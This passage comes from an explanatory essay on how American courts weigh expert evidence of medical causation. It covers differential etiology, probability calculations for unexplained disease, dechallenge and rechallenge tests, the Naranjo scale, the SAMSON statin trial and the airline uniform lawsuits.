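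In Europe the more serious objection is that a manufacturer may have to pay for harm it did not cause. The argument about the cost of mistakes is weaker when one company pays than when a fund does, because a fund blames nobody and everyone shares the cost. Supporters of the new directive can reply that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost through its prices, and that it usually knows far more about the product than the patient does. Disclosure and presumptions also remove the advantage of keeping poor records, an advantage that concerned Berger in American law.

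That reply works when the company has the answer in its files. For a very rare harm, neither side has the answer. A manufacturer that wants to rebut the presumption with data may need a study of millions of people, which neither it nor the patient can produce in time for the trial, so whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

One way to soften this is to make payment proportional to the probability of causation. At a relative risk of 1.5, where the exposure accounts for a third of the cases, the company would pay each exposed patient a third of the damages. Its total bill would roughly match the harm it had caused, whereas a strict 50% rule would let it pay nothing. But the calculation needs a relative risk, which somebody has to guess when there is no population study.

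## Whether ruling out other causes can show that a substance is harmful

Most American plaintiffs have to show that a product probably caused their illness, although legislatures can lower that standard of proof. Plaintiffs without a population study usually rely on a doctor who has ruled out other causes. Judges disagree about whether ruling out other causes can also help show that the product can cause the illness at all.

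### Ruling in and ruling out

In differential etiology, ruling in a cause requires some reason to think that it can produce the illness in people generally, which is a question of general causation. The other step, ruling causes out, relies on facts about the patient and so concerns specific causation.

A doctor who rules out causes can only choose among those on the list. Suppose a doctor lists a virus, an allergy and a wristwatch as possible causes of a runny nose, then excludes the virus and the allergy. The watch remains only because the doctor listed it without good reason. An earlier court mocked such reasoning as the diagnosis of a "watch-induced cold".

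If a doctor could rule out every other cause of a patient's illness, including undiscovered ones, the remaining substance would have to be the cause. That would establish both general causation (the substance can cause the illness) and specific causation (it did so in this patient). But doctors can rule out only the causes they know about, so elimination gives weaker support for general causation when more cases of the disease have no known cause.

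### What it takes to put a substance on the list

Albert Ruggiero began taking Rezulin, a diabetes drug, in May 1997 and died fifteen months later of liver failure caused by cirrhosis. In 2000 the manufacturers stopped distributing the drug at the FDA's request, over concern that it was toxic to the liver. His widow's expert, Douglas Dietrich, reviewed the medical records and blamed Rezulin, but he could not point to any study or other evidence suggesting that Rezulin can cause or worsen cirrhosis. In *Ruggiero v. Warner-Lambert Company* (2005), the Second Circuit upheld the exclusion of Dietrich's opinion. Judge Jacobs wrote that an expert who rules out other causes must also use a "scientifically valid methodology" to rule in the suspected one.

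Klingsberg and Slonim (2005), two defence lawyers, took the decision to mean that an expert always needs an independent basis for general causation. That goes a little further than Jacobs, who allowed that the method might sometimes be enough to show both general and specific causation because of a very rigorous elimination of other causes, the expert's experience or the type of illness. He left that decision to the trial judge. He also declined to reject *McCullock v. H.B. Fuller* (1995), in which the same court had let a doctor testify that fumes from hot glue caused a patient's throat polyps, without any literature linking the two. The doctor had treated the patient and had the glue's safety data sheet, among other evidence.

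The Sixth Circuit accepted a similar combination four years later. In June 2003, David Best lifted a container of pool chemical from a shelf in a Lowe's store in Knoxville, Tennessee, and some of the chemical splashed onto his face and clothes. He immediately felt burning and irritation, and eventually lost his sense of smell. Francisco Moreno, an ear, nose and throat doctor who had once been a chemical engineer, first saw him four months after the accident.

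Moreno ruled in the chemical as a possible cause based on two safety data sheets, one of which warned that it irritates the mucous membranes. He also relied on his knowledge of chemistry and on patients he had treated who lost their sense of smell after inhaling other chlorine compounds. No publication reported that this chemical could have that effect, and Moreno did not know how much Best had inhaled. He ruled out nine of Best's ten medicines and knew nothing about the tenth. He dismissed an unknown cause because he thought one was unlikely to appear "all of a sudden" around the time of the spill.

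The trial judge excluded the doctor's opinion as speculation, but Judge Gilman's opinion in *Best v. Lowe's Home Centers, Inc.* (2009) reversed that ruling and set out a test. The doctor must establish the injury objectively as far as possible, rule in at least one cause by a valid method, and use standard diagnostic techniques to rule out the others. Gilman held that a valid method does not always require published studies. Lowe's had offered no evidence that the tenth medicine could cause loss of smell, but could raise the point at trial.

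The following year, the same circuit threw out a $20.5 million verdict for Jeff Tamraz, a welder with symptoms of Parkinson's disease. His neurologist, Walter Carlini, believed that manganese in welding fumes had triggered the illness. Judge Sutton's opinion in *Jeff Tamraz, et al v. Lincoln Electric Company, et al* (2010) laid out the reasoning:

1. Tamraz had breathed fumes that presumably contained manganese.
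2. He developed the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.
3. Scientists have found genes that cause some cases of the disease.
4. Some writers have suggested that toxins combine with genes to cause others.
5. Manganese causes a related disorder, manganism, so it might be one of those toxins.
6. Tamraz might have the genes.
7. Manganese might have triggered them.

Carlini acknowledged that the fourth, fifth and sixth steps were speculative. He knew of no study linking manganese to Parkinson's disease, and Tamraz had no family history of the disease. If each of these steps independently had an even chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be one in eight.

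The last step was also weak. More than a million Americans have Parkinson's disease, and most cases have no known cause. When lawyers asked how to tell an ordinary case in a welder from one that manganese had triggered, Carlini named tests he could do but had not done. He stressed that Tamraz fell ill young, in his early forties, but he also estimated that about a tenth of patients develop symptoms before 50, which would be roughly 100,000 Americans.

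Judge Martin, who had joined the decision in *Best*, dissented. He pointed out that the trial court had held three weeks of hearings in the wider welding litigation and had found the evidence reliable enough to support the claim that welding fumes can cause, contribute to or accelerate a condition that some doctors diagnose as Parkinson's disease. Sutton left that finding alone and ruled only on Carlini's reasoning, which did not draw on the other experts. A better-prepared witness might have been admitted, so the result is less harsh than it looks, but Tamraz still lost his verdict.

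*Ruggiero*, *Best* and *Tamraz* conflict less than their outcomes suggest. None of the three courts let elimination alone put a substance on the list of possible causes. Moreno had independent grounds in *Best*, and Gilman distinguished *Ruggiero* because Dietrich had none. The courts disagree over how good those grounds must be. Moreno reasoned from a chemical that irritates the lining of the nose to a worse injury in the same place, while Carlini, in *Tamraz*, reasoned from one brain disorder to another that typically damages a different part of the brain. A judge can accept Moreno's inference and reject Carlini's under the same test.

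The Sixth Circuit built on *Tamraz* in *Pluck v. BP Oil Pipeline Co.*, where it upheld the exclusion of another expert, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The Supreme Court has cited *Best* and *Westberry* as examples of courts admitting testimony on causation without statistically significant data, but Schachtman Law dismisses that remark as irrelevant.

### The arithmetic of unexplained disease

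Suppose that each year 7 people in every million develop a certain disease for no known reason. Before anyone examines a patient, there is an even chance that a new drug also causes the disease. If it does, it adds another 7 cases per million users each year. A user then develops the disease, and her doctor correctly rules out every known cause.

If the drug is harmful, 14 users in a million will have an unexplained case, and if it is harmless, 7 will. Her illness is therefore twice as likely if the drug is harmful, which raises the chance that it is harmful from one half to two thirds. But even a harmful drug causes only half of the 14 cases. The chance that it caused hers is 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. In general,

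chance that the exposure caused the case = (q × a) / (b + q × a)

where *b* is the rate of unexplained cases that occur anyway, *a* is the rate that the exposure would add if harmful, and *q* is the prior chance that it is harmful.

Excluding the known causes did raise the chance that the drug was responsible. Suppose those causes produce another 21 cases per million. Before the doctor excluded them, the chance was 3.5 / 31.5, or 11%. Excluding them tripled it to 33%. But the doctor cannot raise it further by elimination, because the other 7 cases per million have no known cause to exclude.

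To get above 50%, *q* × *a* must be larger than *b*. The table shows some cases where this can happen and some where it cannot.

| Unexplained cases per million (*b*) | Cases added if harmful (*a*) | Prior chance of harm (*q*) | Chance that the exposure caused the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 50% | 33% |
| 7 | 7 | 95% | 49% |
| 7 | 21 | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | 21 | 95% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 50% | 88% |
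| 0.5 | 7 | 10% | 58% |

A strong prior belief that a drug is harmful is not enough to show that it caused a particular case. If the drug only doubles the disease rate (a relative risk of 2), even certainty that it is harmful makes the probability that it caused the case exactly 50%. A very low background rate is more helpful. When a disease almost never occurs without an outside cause, a doctor who has excluded the known causes can attribute a case to a substance with only a 10% prior probability of being harmful. A rare disease can still be hard to attribute if most cases are unexplained and the exposure adds little to their number.

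Even one third may be too high for the chance that the drug caused the patient's illness. Raising the chance that the drug is harmful from one half to two thirds is justified only if the patient is a randomly chosen user who happened to fall ill. But courts hear only from people who did fall ill, and among a million users some unexplained cases are almost certain whether or not the drug is harmful. If a court knows only that at least one such patient exists, the chance that the drug is harmful stays at about one half, and the chance that it caused her illness falls to a quarter.

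Timing can reduce the background rate, which is the best argument for the result in *Best*. Suppose that 300 adults in a million lose their sense of smell each year for no known reason. About 100 would do so in the four months between Best's accident and his first visit to Moreno. Suppose also that there was a 10% chance that the pool chemical could destroy the sense of smell, and that if so, it would affect 1% of people splashed in the face. Multiplying these gives 1,000 expected cases per million people splashed, so the chance that the chemical caused Best's loss would be 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. If it would harm only one in a thousand people splashed, the chance would be 50%. Moreno's conclusion therefore depended on how dangerous such a splash is, which he could judge only from his other patients and his knowledge of chemistry.

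Judges have sometimes ignored unexplained cases of a disease. Sanders and colleagues give an example in which 40% of cases have no known cause, 35% have cause A and 25% have cause B. Leaving out the unexplained cases raises A's share from 35% to 58%, enough to win a lawsuit, without any new evidence about A.

In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products*, an appeals court allowed the plaintiff's expert to testify that benzene can cause the plaintiff's rare form of leukaemia. The case later failed on specific causation, which is whether benzene had caused his own illness. Between 70% and 80% of cases of acute myeloid leukaemia have no known cause, so the trial judge held that ruling out smoking and obesity revealed little about the cause of the plaintiff's.

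The trial judge in *Perry v. Novartis* (2008) suggested a way around this difficulty. A child had developed a lymphoma after using Elidel, an eczema cream that contains an immune-suppressing drug. Doctors already knew that similar drugs are associated with lymphomas in transplant patients. The judge proposed comparing the child's disease with those cases, because a close match would have made an unknown cause less likely. But the comparison did not support the family's claim. The transplant lymphomas typically arose in a different type of immune cell, and none had appeared sooner than 1.7 years after the transplant. Doctors found the child's lymphoma less than seven months after she first used the cream.

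A doctor can also wrongly rule out a known cause. In *Bowen v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours*, experts blamed a fungicide for a child's birth defects and ruled out a genetic syndrome because she met too few of the criteria for it. A later test found that she had a gene mutation, and everyone previously found to have that mutation had been diagnosed with the syndrome.

### From groups to one patient

*Differential Etiology*, by Sanders and colleagues, traces these problems to a mismatch between science and law. Scientists mostly study the effects of causes, for example by comparing the rates of diabetes in people who do and don't take a drug, while a court has to find the cause of an effect that has already occurred in one person. Researchers rarely study that question separately, so an expert has to draw on the same group studies used to assess general causation. The article treats differential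 etiology as a statistical inference that combines those studies with facts about the patient, although courts have too often treated it as a logical deduction.

Facts about an individual can greatly strengthen the inference. The formula (RR − 1) / RR gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation, because an exposure may prevent some cases while it causes others. Sanders and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary gene that affects recovery from headaches. Half the population has variant G and recovers within half an hour 24% of the time without aspirin, but never with it. The other half has variant N and recovers 60% of the time with aspirin, but never without it. Overall, 30% recover with aspirin and 12% without it, a relative risk of 2.5, so the probability that aspirin caused a given recovery is at least 60%. But anyone who recovered after taking aspirin must have variant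 N and would not have recovered without it, so for someone who knows about the gene, the probability is 100%.

Other risk factors make this harder because they are not always alternative explanations to the exposure. Sanders and colleagues give invented yearly rates of endometrial cancer per 100,000 women: 50 among women who are neither obese nor taking oestrogen, 200 among those only taking oestrogen, 150 among those who are only obese, and 300 among those who are both. Oestrogen accounts for 150 of the 200 cases among users who are not obese, or 75%, but 150 of the 300 among obese users, or 50%. These rates assume that the two risks add together. If they multiplied instead, the rate among obese users would be 600, and oestrogen would account for 450 of those cases, or 75% again. Obesity might therefore weaken a woman's case against the manufacturer or make no difference to it, and a doctor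 cannot find out which by examining her.

### Obesity, Roundup and Lipitor

The outcome of *Engilis v. Monsanto* depended on how an expert ruled out obesity as a cause of cancer. Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida several times a month from 1990 to 2015. In 2014 doctors diagnosed him with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a type of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Andrew Schneider, an oncologist, relied on other experts to establish Roundup as a possible cause. He then ruled out many other risk factors. He excluded obesity because a "fact sheet" described Engilis as "negative" for it.

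At a hearing, Monsanto's lawyer showed Schneider records giving Engilis a body mass index of about 33 in both 2000 and 2014, above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider replied that the distribution of body fat matters more, but he had never examined Engilis or seen a photograph, and conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause the disease. He cited his 34 years of practice, in which he had seen both fat and thin people get it, and an article he had found online the night before the hearing, which reported that only three of forty studies showed a link.

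Judge Christen's opinion in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025) upheld the exclusion of Schneider's testimony. His report had not discussed whether obesity can cause lymphoma, and the article could not make up for that omission. His recollection of patients proved little, since a doctor would see both fat and thin patients even if obesity doubled the risk. Settling the matter would require comparing those patients with the numbers of fat and thin people who stay healthy, which a doctor cannot do from clinical experience alone.

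Christen confirmed that an expert need not eliminate every other possible cause or identify a sole cause. But an expert who rejects a cause must give scientifically sound reasons. Schneider might have done better to accept obesity as a possible contributor and argue from data that Roundup was still a substantial factor. As the oestrogen example shows, that argument would need an estimate of the size of each risk and of how the two combine.

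The plaintiffs in the Lipitor litigation had such estimates, but the estimates weakened their case. More than 3,000 women claimed that this cholesterol drug had given them diabetes, according to Justia's summary of the Fourth Circuit's *Plaintiffs Appealing Case Management Order 100 v. Pfizer, Inc.* (2018). In one test case, the expert Elizabeth Murphy put the relative risk from Lipitor at 1.6. She acknowledged studies that found much higher relative risks for some of the plaintiff's other risk factors: more than 5 for her body mass index and 12 for her adult weight gain. The plaintiff's high blood pressure had a relative risk of 1.76.

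At a relative risk of 1.6, the drug would account for 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%, of the diabetes among women who took it. For a woman with a high body mass index, that share stays the same if the two risks multiply and falls to 0.6 / 5.6, or about 11%, if they add. Both figures are below 50%, so Murphy needed some fact about this plaintiff that set her apart from the average.

The trial judge found no such fact. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hempstead v. Pfizer Inc*, Murphy never explained why the other substantial risks had not caused the diabetes. Hollingsworth LLP, which had filed a brief in the case, describes the appeal ruling as finding that her conclusion rested essentially on the plaintiff having developed diabetes after taking Lipitor. Alexander, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, says Murphy had not claimed to use differential diagnosis. After the trial judge excluded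 her testimony, the plaintiffs' lead counsel conceded at a hearing, quoted in *In re Lipitor Atorvastatin*, that no differential diagnosis in the remaining cases would survive the same reasoning.

*Westberry* came from the same circuit, but the two decisions are compatible. Westberry's sinuses improved when he avoided the dust, and GGAB hardly disputed that talc could irritate them. In the other case, the plaintiff had several strong risk factors for diabetes, which is a common disease, and studies of people taking the drug suggested a modest effect. Ruling out other causes can make up for missing data more easily than it can outweigh contrary data.

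### The best defence of clinical judgement

In *Best*, Gilman appealed to medical practice, calling differential diagnosis a "standard scientific technique". But in the 2025 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, Wong and colleagues call differential etiology a legal invention. With a stroke, for instance, doctors need to know whether a vessel has burst or been blocked by a clot, because that determines the treatment. Doctors keep several hypotheses open, weigh the benefits and harms of each test or treatment, and revise their view as the patient responds.

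Ruling out other causes is sound reasoning when the list of possible causes is good, even though the method has a legal origin. Some doctors also test for outside causes directly. Sanders and colleagues mention allergists, who expose a patient to one substance after another and watch for a reaction.

The best defence of clinical judgement is that experience can supply the background rate when no study has measured it. In *Messick v. Novartis* (2014), a plaintiff claimed that intravenous bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, had caused bone in her jaw to die. Her expert, who had extensive experience with the condition, testified that patients without cancer or radiation exposure develop a lasting form of it only if they have had those drugs intravenously. If he was right, *b* is close to zero and ruling out other causes works well. He also relied on published literature, which Christen stressed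 when distinguishing the case from Schneider's.

Clinical judgement is most useful for harms that are rare in the population but common among people exposed to the substance. Suppose a doctor has followed 3,000 similar patients who never took a drug and has seen no case of a disease. By the rule of three, the background rate is probably below 1,000 per million. If there is an even chance that the drug is harmful, and a harmful drug would injure 1% of users, the expected number of cases it causes is 5,000 per million users, compared with at most 1,000 from other causes. The probability that it caused a given user's case is then at least 5,000 / 6,000, or 83%. But if a harmful drug would injure only 7 users in a million, the doctor's experience is almost no help, because a background rate far too low for one doctor to notice could account for every case.

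Christen drew a related distinction between rare and common diseases. Extensive clinical experience may be especially informative, "and perhaps necessary", for a rare disease, but less so for a common one with a substantial literature. The point about common diseases is persuasive. For a rare disease, a specialist's experience may indeed be the best evidence available, but a specialist who sees only people with the disease cannot count the exposed people who stay well.

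A second defence is fairness, since judges are reluctant to demand data that nobody has. Sanders and colleagues accept that the amount of evidence an expert needs is partly a question of policy, but they object when a judge lowers the requirement without giving reasons, for example by declaring only that differential diagnosis is a recognised method. They criticise a 2019 ruling in the Roundup litigation for suggesting that courts should typically admit opinions on specific causation that "lean strongly toward the 'art' side" of medicine. The judge in that litigation, Vince Chhabria, later excluded Schneider's opinion in *Engilis*.

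## What stopping and restarting an exposure proves

A doctor who rules out other causes still has to know how often the illness occurs without the exposure. Stopping and restarting the exposure can avoid this problem because it compares two periods in the same patient. Judges value such evidence but disagree about how much it proves. Westberry won partly because his sinuses cleared when he stayed off work. The *Rider* plaintiffs lost partly because the patients in their reports had not had strokes. For many symptoms, the value of the test depends on whether the patient knew when the exposure had resumed.

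### An experiment on one person

When a patient stops an exposure (dechallenge) and restarts it (rechallenge), their genes, age and medical history are the same with and without the exposure. These factors therefore can't explain a difference between the two periods, as they might if the doctor compared two different people.

The method needs a harm that reverses quickly. If a symptom takes a year to fade, many other things that happened that year could explain the improvement. The symptom also has to be stable while the exposure stays the same, because a headache that comes and goes by itself will sometimes go just after a patient stops a drug. Nothing else should change at the same time as the exposure. A doctor who stops a drug and prescribes steroids for the rash can't tell which of the two cleared it, and a worker on holiday gets away from stress and colleagues as well as from dust.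 Finally, the same harm should return each time the exposure restarts. A cough after the second dose doesn't confirm that the first dose caused a rash.

Cancer does not meet these conditions because a tumour takes years to develop and does not usually disappear when the exposure ends. Death does not meet them either, nor does a single stroke, as the Parlodel cases showed. If such a harm continues after the exposure ends, that is no evidence for the defence either, because damage can be permanent whatever caused it.

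### How much one cycle proves

Suppose that a symptom has a 0.3 probability of fading by chance around the time the exposure stops, and a 0.1 probability of returning by chance when it restarts. If the exposure is the cause, each probability is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the exposure is the cause, divided by its probability if it is not. For one complete cycle it is

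(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.64 / 0.03 ≈ 21

Most of the combined ratio of about 21 comes from restarting the exposure, which contributes a factor of 8. Stopping it contributes a factor of less than 3 (0.8 / 0.3), because symptoms often fade on their own. If a second cycle is independent of the first, the ratios for the two cycles multiply to about 455.

To turn the ratio into a probability, the doctor needs a starting estimate of how likely the exposure is to be the cause. If that estimate is 10%, one cycle raises it to 70% and two cycles raise it to 98%. If it is 1%, one cycle raises it to 18% and two raise it to 82%. A test on one patient can therefore provide strong evidence without a population study. But if the symptom fades and does not return, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.6, which makes the exposure a less likely cause than it was before the test.

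Published cases call for more caution. If 1,000 doctors each stopped and restarted a harmless drug once, about 30 would see the symptom fade and return by chance, and those 30 would be the most likely to write a case report. If all 1,000 repeated the cycle, only about one would see the symptom fade and return both times.

The figure of 455 depends on independence, and expectation can destroy that. A patient who believes that a tablet makes her ill may feel ill whenever she knows she has taken it, whatever the tablet contains. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. Suppose that among patients whose symptoms the drug did not cause, one in five responds in this way, with the same 0.8 probabilities as a patient whom the drug really harms. The probability of a positive cycle when the drug is not the cause is now

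0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.152

and the likelihood ratio falls from 21 to about 4.2. A second cycle raises it only to 5.0. A hundred more would add almost nothing, because the patients who keep reacting include all the expectant ones, and repetition does nothing to remove them. From a starting probability of 10%, two positive cycles now lead to 36%, which would lose a civil case.

Adding a placebo makes repetition informative again. Suppose the patient takes the drug in one period and an identical-looking placebo in another, without knowing which is which. If the drug is the cause, and only the 0.1 chance of a symptom remains on the placebo, the probability of reacting only to the drug is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If expectation is the cause, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Each pair of periods with this result therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at least 4.5 in favor of the drug, and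 four such pairs give about 410.

### The Naranjo scale and the WHO categories

Doctors who monitor drug safety have tried to make these judgements more uniform. The best-known tool is a scale of ten questions that the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto published in 1981. An answer of "don't know" scores 0 on every question.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
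| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the drug stopped, or after a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the drug resumed? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug in body fluids at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 |
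| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

To test the scale, two physicians and four pharmacists assessed 63 suspected reactions. Using only definitions of the four categories, pairs of assessors agreed in 38% to 63% of cases. With the scale, they agreed in 83% to 92%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

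Two assessors can agree on a total and still be wrong, though, if the points they add up are badly chosen. Nor does "probable" on this scale mean a probability above 50%. A symptom that follows a drug, fades when the patient stops and returns when the patient resumes scores 2 + 1 + 2, enough for "probable". If the symptom also returns with a placebo, which ought to count heavily against the drug, the total drops by only one point. An earlier published report of the same reaction would add that point back, so the case would remain "probable" unless the assessor also deducted a point for expectation as another possible cause.

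The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which collects reports of drug reactions for the World Health Organization, uses the WHO-UMC system to sort reports into categories without assigning points. For a "certain" reaction, the timing must be plausible, no disease or other drug may explain the event, and the response to withdrawal must make medical sense. The event must also be an objective and specific disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, with a satisfactory rechallenge if one is necessary. "Probable" requires a reasonable response to withdrawal but does not require rechallenge. A disease or another drug could also explain a "possible" reaction. The remaining categories are "unlikely" and two for reports that lack information.

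Requiring an objective disorder is an advantage over the Naranjo scale, because an unblinded report of aching would not normally qualify as certain. But words such as "plausible" and "reasonable" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. The Toronto assessors had similar latitude before they were given the scale, and they often disagreed.

### When one report can be enough

Some individual cases are convincing without any restart. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented report can establish:

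- **The drug is in the lesion.** Triamterene, a drug that increases urine flow, can form kidney stones. If a stone consists mostly of triamterene, the drug must at least have played a major part in forming it. If the stone contains only a trace, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there.
- **The place or pattern of the injury identifies the drug.** A mouth ulcer where a patient held an aspirin tablet is one example, and tissue damage where a cancer drug leaked out of a vein is another.
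- **A physical test reproduces the harm.** For a suspected allergy to a drug in sunlight, a doctor can put patches on the skin with and without the drug, and expose some of each to ultraviolet light.
- **The product carried an infection.** The organism in the patient has to match the one in the product.

None of these depends on the time course of the illness. Each can also prove general and specific causation together, because a drug shown to have formed one patient's kidney stone can form kidney stones. Aronson and Hauben add that researchers would still need other studies to measure the risk. A court deciding one person's claim may not need that number.

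However, few lawsuits concern such injuries. A lymphoma does not contain the drug that caused it, and Parkinson's disease in a welder looks much like Parkinson's disease in anyone else. The liver damage in *Benedi* is probably the nearest example among the cases above, although the defence disputed what the slides showed. Skin reactions are more promising, because a doctor can reproduce them on a small patch of skin next to a control.

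### The statin trial

An ordinary stop-and-restart test can mislead, as it can with statins, which lower cholesterol. Many people stop taking statins because of aches or tiredness. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, people on statins reported no more symptoms than people on placebo. A doctor who has seen a patient's aches disappear off the drug and return on it may reasonably feel that the trials missed something.

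*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial called SAMSON. It recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Most had tried at least two different statins. Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month, in a random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable), and could stop a month's tablets early if their symptoms became unbearable.

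The average score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 in the placebo months and 16.3 in the statin months. Symptoms were therefore clearly worse on tablets of either kind, but the difference between statin and placebo was well within what chance could produce. The share of the extra symptoms that placebo reproduced, which the researchers call the nocebo ratio, was

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

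so about 90% of the burden came from taking a tablet and not from the statin in it.

Howard and colleagues had planned to work out this ratio for each person separately. Some participants had almost the same symptoms with statins as without tablets, or even fewer, so the denominator was close to zero or negative. The planned calculation gave 2.2, with a 95% interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. A statistician from outside the team advised pooling the scores first. Changing a trial's main measure after results start to arrive is usually a reason for suspicion, but here the three monthly averages support the same conclusion without any ratio.

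For a court, the timing matters more than the averages. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days of stopping the tablet on 50% of occasions when it was a statin and on 60% when it was a placebo. Neither how severe symptoms were on starting nor how much they eased on stopping helped to distinguish the statin from the placebo. A doctor who saw only the statin months and the months without tablets would have seen a convincing dechallenge and rechallenge in many of these patients, and would have wrongly blamed the statin.

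Informal tests have another flaw, which a placebo alone would not fix. People tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, and would often have improved anyway. They restart it when they feel well, and can then only stay the same or get worse, so even a symptom that fluctuates at random will seem to follow the drug. The trial avoided this by fixing the schedule beforehand.

The results do not prove that statins never cause symptoms. Participants stopped early in 21.6% of statin months and 17.2% of placebo months, and the interval around that difference is compatible with a real effect. One person had extreme symptoms immediately in the second and third statin months, though not in the first. Another had marked symptoms in both statin months and withdrew before trying a placebo. Either could react unusually to statins, which the averages would not show. The trial also tested only one statin at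 one dose, for symptoms that come on quickly, and it excluded people who had had dangerous side effects such as rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle.

Half of the participants were back on statins six months after the trial, including ten who had stopped tablets early during it.

### Unblinded tests in court

Almost every stop-and-restart test that reaches a court is unblinded, so the patient knew when the exposure stopped and often had a theory about its effects. SAMSON gives a judge good reason to discount such a test when the symptom is an ache, fatigue or a headache, because expecting harm can produce these symptoms (the nocebo effect). A judge can therefore believe that a plaintiff is truthful and still doubt that the test identified the cause. Expectation is a much poorer explanation for a steep rise in liver enzymes, or for the 70% blockage that Larrazet saw in his patient's artery.

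A lawsuit gives people more reasons to notice and remember symptoms, so a test is stronger evidence if it happened before anyone thought of suing, if the doctor recorded the results at the time, and if the date of the restart did not depend on how the patient felt. A blinded test is best, and it is often feasible because the mild, reversible symptoms that expectation influences most are also the safest to provoke again. Rule 702 does not mention blinding, but under *Kumho* a judge could fairly ask why an expert relied on the patient's recollections when a blinded test would have been easy.

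Defendants can also read too much into the trial. The ninety per cent figure is for one drug, in volunteers who had already decided that they couldn't tolerate it. Defendants can't assume that expectation causes the same share of any plaintiff's symptoms, particularly if the symptoms began before the plaintiff had heard of the danger.

### The airline uniforms

Airline uniforms seem ideal for this kind of test because employees wear them for a shift and then take them off, and itching or a rash can appear and fade quickly. Two groups of airline workers sued over uniforms that they said had made them ill, and both lost in the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

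The first case, the Seventh Circuit's *Gilbert v. Lands' End, Inc.* (2025), concerned uniforms that Delta gave to 64,000 employees. The dye came off on skin and belongings, and hundreds of people complained of rashes, headaches, fatigue, memory problems and trouble breathing. The 605 who sued over their health relied on an expert, Michael Freeman. His data came entirely from a questionnaire about which ailments people had after wearing the uniforms and when they had them.

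Lands' End had written the questionnaire to speed up the litigation, and it went only to people who were already suing. Freeman admitted that some of the answers made no sense. Nobody had asked the same questions of employees who stayed well. He used the answers without discussing these problems in his report, and the trial judge excluded his opinion.

Judge Jackson-Akiwumi, who wrote the opinion upholding that ruling, contrasted Freeman's work with a study of Alaska Airlines crew. The airline introduced new uniforms in 2011 and replaced them in 2014. In *Symptoms related to new flight attendant uniforms*, McNeely, Staffa and colleagues (2018) compared the symptoms of 684 flight attendants before, during and after those years, in effect a challenge and dechallenge of a whole workforce. They found that the uniforms were associated with health effects, but acknowledged that talk among the crew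 could have led attendants to report more symptoms. They argued that this risk was small because the survey covered hundreds of items about general health. The survey's breadth helps, but the attendants were not blinded, since they knew which uniform they had on.

The court thought it might have been enough for Freeman to acknowledge the weaknesses in the data and consider a remedy. It did not require a controlled study or even a review of medical records. An expert could meet this modest standard and still be wrong about the uniforms.

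Freeman also used a modified Naranjo scale. Lands' End objected that the scientific literature supported using the scale only for drugs, and that Freeman had altered it to favour his clients. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on this objection, because the employees had already lost on the questionnaire and on their failure to prove a defect. The objection is a good one, because on the standard points, a rash that began with the uniform, faded in other clothes and returned with the uniform would be "probable" before anyone had tested the cloth. The employees' lawyers asked the Supreme Court in April for 60 more days to seek review (Hogan, *Amended Application for Extension of Time*, 2026).

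American Airlines introduced uniforms from Twin Hill in 2016, with similar results. The records in that dispute contain more on-off evidence. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, reviewed a database of complaints collected by the flight attendants' union. According to the appendix to its findings (NIOSH, 2018), many attendants described itching or burning within seconds to hours of putting the uniform on. Many also described irritation on skin that the lining or their underwear did not cover. The covered skin is a sort of control, on the same person at the same time, and the pattern resembles the second kind of evidence on Aronson and Hauben's list.

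It points to contact with the cloth, but not necessarily to a toxic chemical. An allergic skin reaction usually takes a day or two to develop, so itching within seconds fits rough fabric better. Some employees compared the sweaters to cactus needles or fibreglass. NIOSH (2018) concluded in its letter to the airline that chemicals in the uniforms, or the roughness of the fabric, had possibly caused skin symptoms in some employees. No single chemical or garment accounted for the complaints as a whole.

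From October 2016, employees could go back to their old uniforms, which gave thousands of them the chance of a dechallenge. This could have been informative, but some who switched said they still reacted near colleagues wearing Twin Hill clothing. Switching back can't test whether the uniform caused the symptoms if the uniform is blamed whether they stop or continue. NIOSH also thought reactions to colleagues' uniforms unlikely, because the chemicals in the cloth hardly evaporate at cabin temperatures.

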